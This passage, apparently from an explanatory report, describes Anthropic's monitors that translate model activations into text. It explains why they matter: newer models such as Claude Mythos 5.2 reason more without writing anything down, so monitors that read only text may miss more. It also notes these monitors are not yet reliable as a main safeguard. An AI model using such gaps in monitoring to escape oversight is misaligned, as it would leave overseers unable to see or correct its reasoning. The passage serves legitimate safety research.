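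Anthropic is investing in such tools despite these problems because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only a model's text may miss more (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving practical and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, but does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard.
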